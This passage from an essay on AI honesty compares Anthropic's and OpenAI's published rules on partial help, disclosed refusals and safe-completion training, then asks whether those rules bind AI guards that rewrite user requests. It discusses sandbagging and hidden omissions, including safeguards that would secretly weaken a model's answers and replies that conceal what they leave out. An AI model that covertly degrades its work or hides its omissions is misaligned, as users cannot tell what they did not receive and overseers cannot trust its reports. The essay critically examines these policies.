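Both companies have published rules about partial help, and neither approves of the kind that Zheng and colleagues tested. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, and says the right attitude is that of a "transparent conscientious objector". Mowshowitz quotes this requirement in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and considers it a good rule for people as well.

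OpenAI likewise wants a model to say openly when it can't carry out an instruction, and then attempt the rest. If a local law forces the model to leave something out, it must state in each reply what type of information it removed and why. OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue hidden goals that materially influence their answers or choice of tools "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level".

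The last phrase leaves a gap, because the relevant authority may be the business that deployed the model, not the user. A business can explicitly override OpenAI's default rule against misleading people. In one example, a business instructs its chatbot not to reveal which model it is built on, and OpenAI approves of the chatbot telling a user that it isn't sure. Anthropic gives businesses less room to mislead users.

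For cases involving confidential or dangerous information, OpenAI also ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the confidential information. So OpenAI permits a lie of omission in these cases, but only where an open refusal would itself reveal the secret. Few of a guard's changes meet that condition. For example, telling a user that the guard archived some backups reveals nothing dangerous.

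OpenAI changed its recommended style of refusal to "safe completion" in September 2025 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the training method, which OpenAI first used in GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was harmful, then either answered fully or refused. GPT-5 learned to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives.

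During training, each reply to a safety-related request earns a reward

$$r=h\times s,$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2. A safe reply with useful alternatives might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, so training pushes the model towards replies of that kind.

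In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what current, battery and wiring are needed to ignite a firework composition from 25 metres away. The older model o3 supplied the figures. GPT-5's reply first states that it can't give detailed instructions or calculate the chance of a misfire, explains why, and then offers safety standards and a checklist of questions for the manufacturer. A licensed display operator who reads this knows what was left out and can look for it elsewhere.

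The formula does not guarantee that openness. Yuan and colleagues count a "transparent, well-reasoned" refusal as one way to be helpful, but a reply can also score well by directly answering part of the question. If a vague answer that hides its omissions and an open one both score 0.7 for helpfulness, they earn the same reward. The researchers' evaluation of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT likewise scored safety and helpfulness but did not separately score whether a reply admitted leaving something out. Adding such a score would be a fairly small change. A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), aims to make refusals more useful by adding an explanation and constructive alternatives while keeping the refusal itself intact.

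### Do these rules apply to a guard?

As written, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution mostly don't apply to AI guards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec covers "the model, not the entire product", and lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the product's other layers. Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models "don't fully fit this constitution", which could include a model trained to be a guard. Neither document covers a simple program that rewrites commands.

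There are good reasons to give guards some rules of their own. A guard may need to hide things from the agent it checks. It also has a much narrower job than a chatbot, so it doesn't need instructions about tact or political balance.

None of this is a reason to hide an alteration from the user. Anthropic forbade Claude to sandbag, and then designed safeguards for Fable 5 that would have secretly weakened its answers. Claude could have followed the rule while users still got the secretly weakened answers it was meant to prevent. A law firm that promised its clients honest letters could not excuse dishonest ones by saying that the post room had changed what the lawyers wrote. Users deal with the whole product and can't tell which part of it altered their request.

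For its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI promises further transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for example through hidden system messages or because of local law. Because this is a promise by the company, it could reasonably extend to a guard that reroutes or rewrites requests. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to make the same commitment, but doesn't require it.

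Models don't always follow a rule, even when it clearly applies. When OpenAI tested how well its models complied with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Training can make a model more likely to disclose a change, but can't guarantee disclosure. With a guard, however, a few lines of ordinary code can send the user a message every time the guard alters an instruction, whether or not the model mentions the change.
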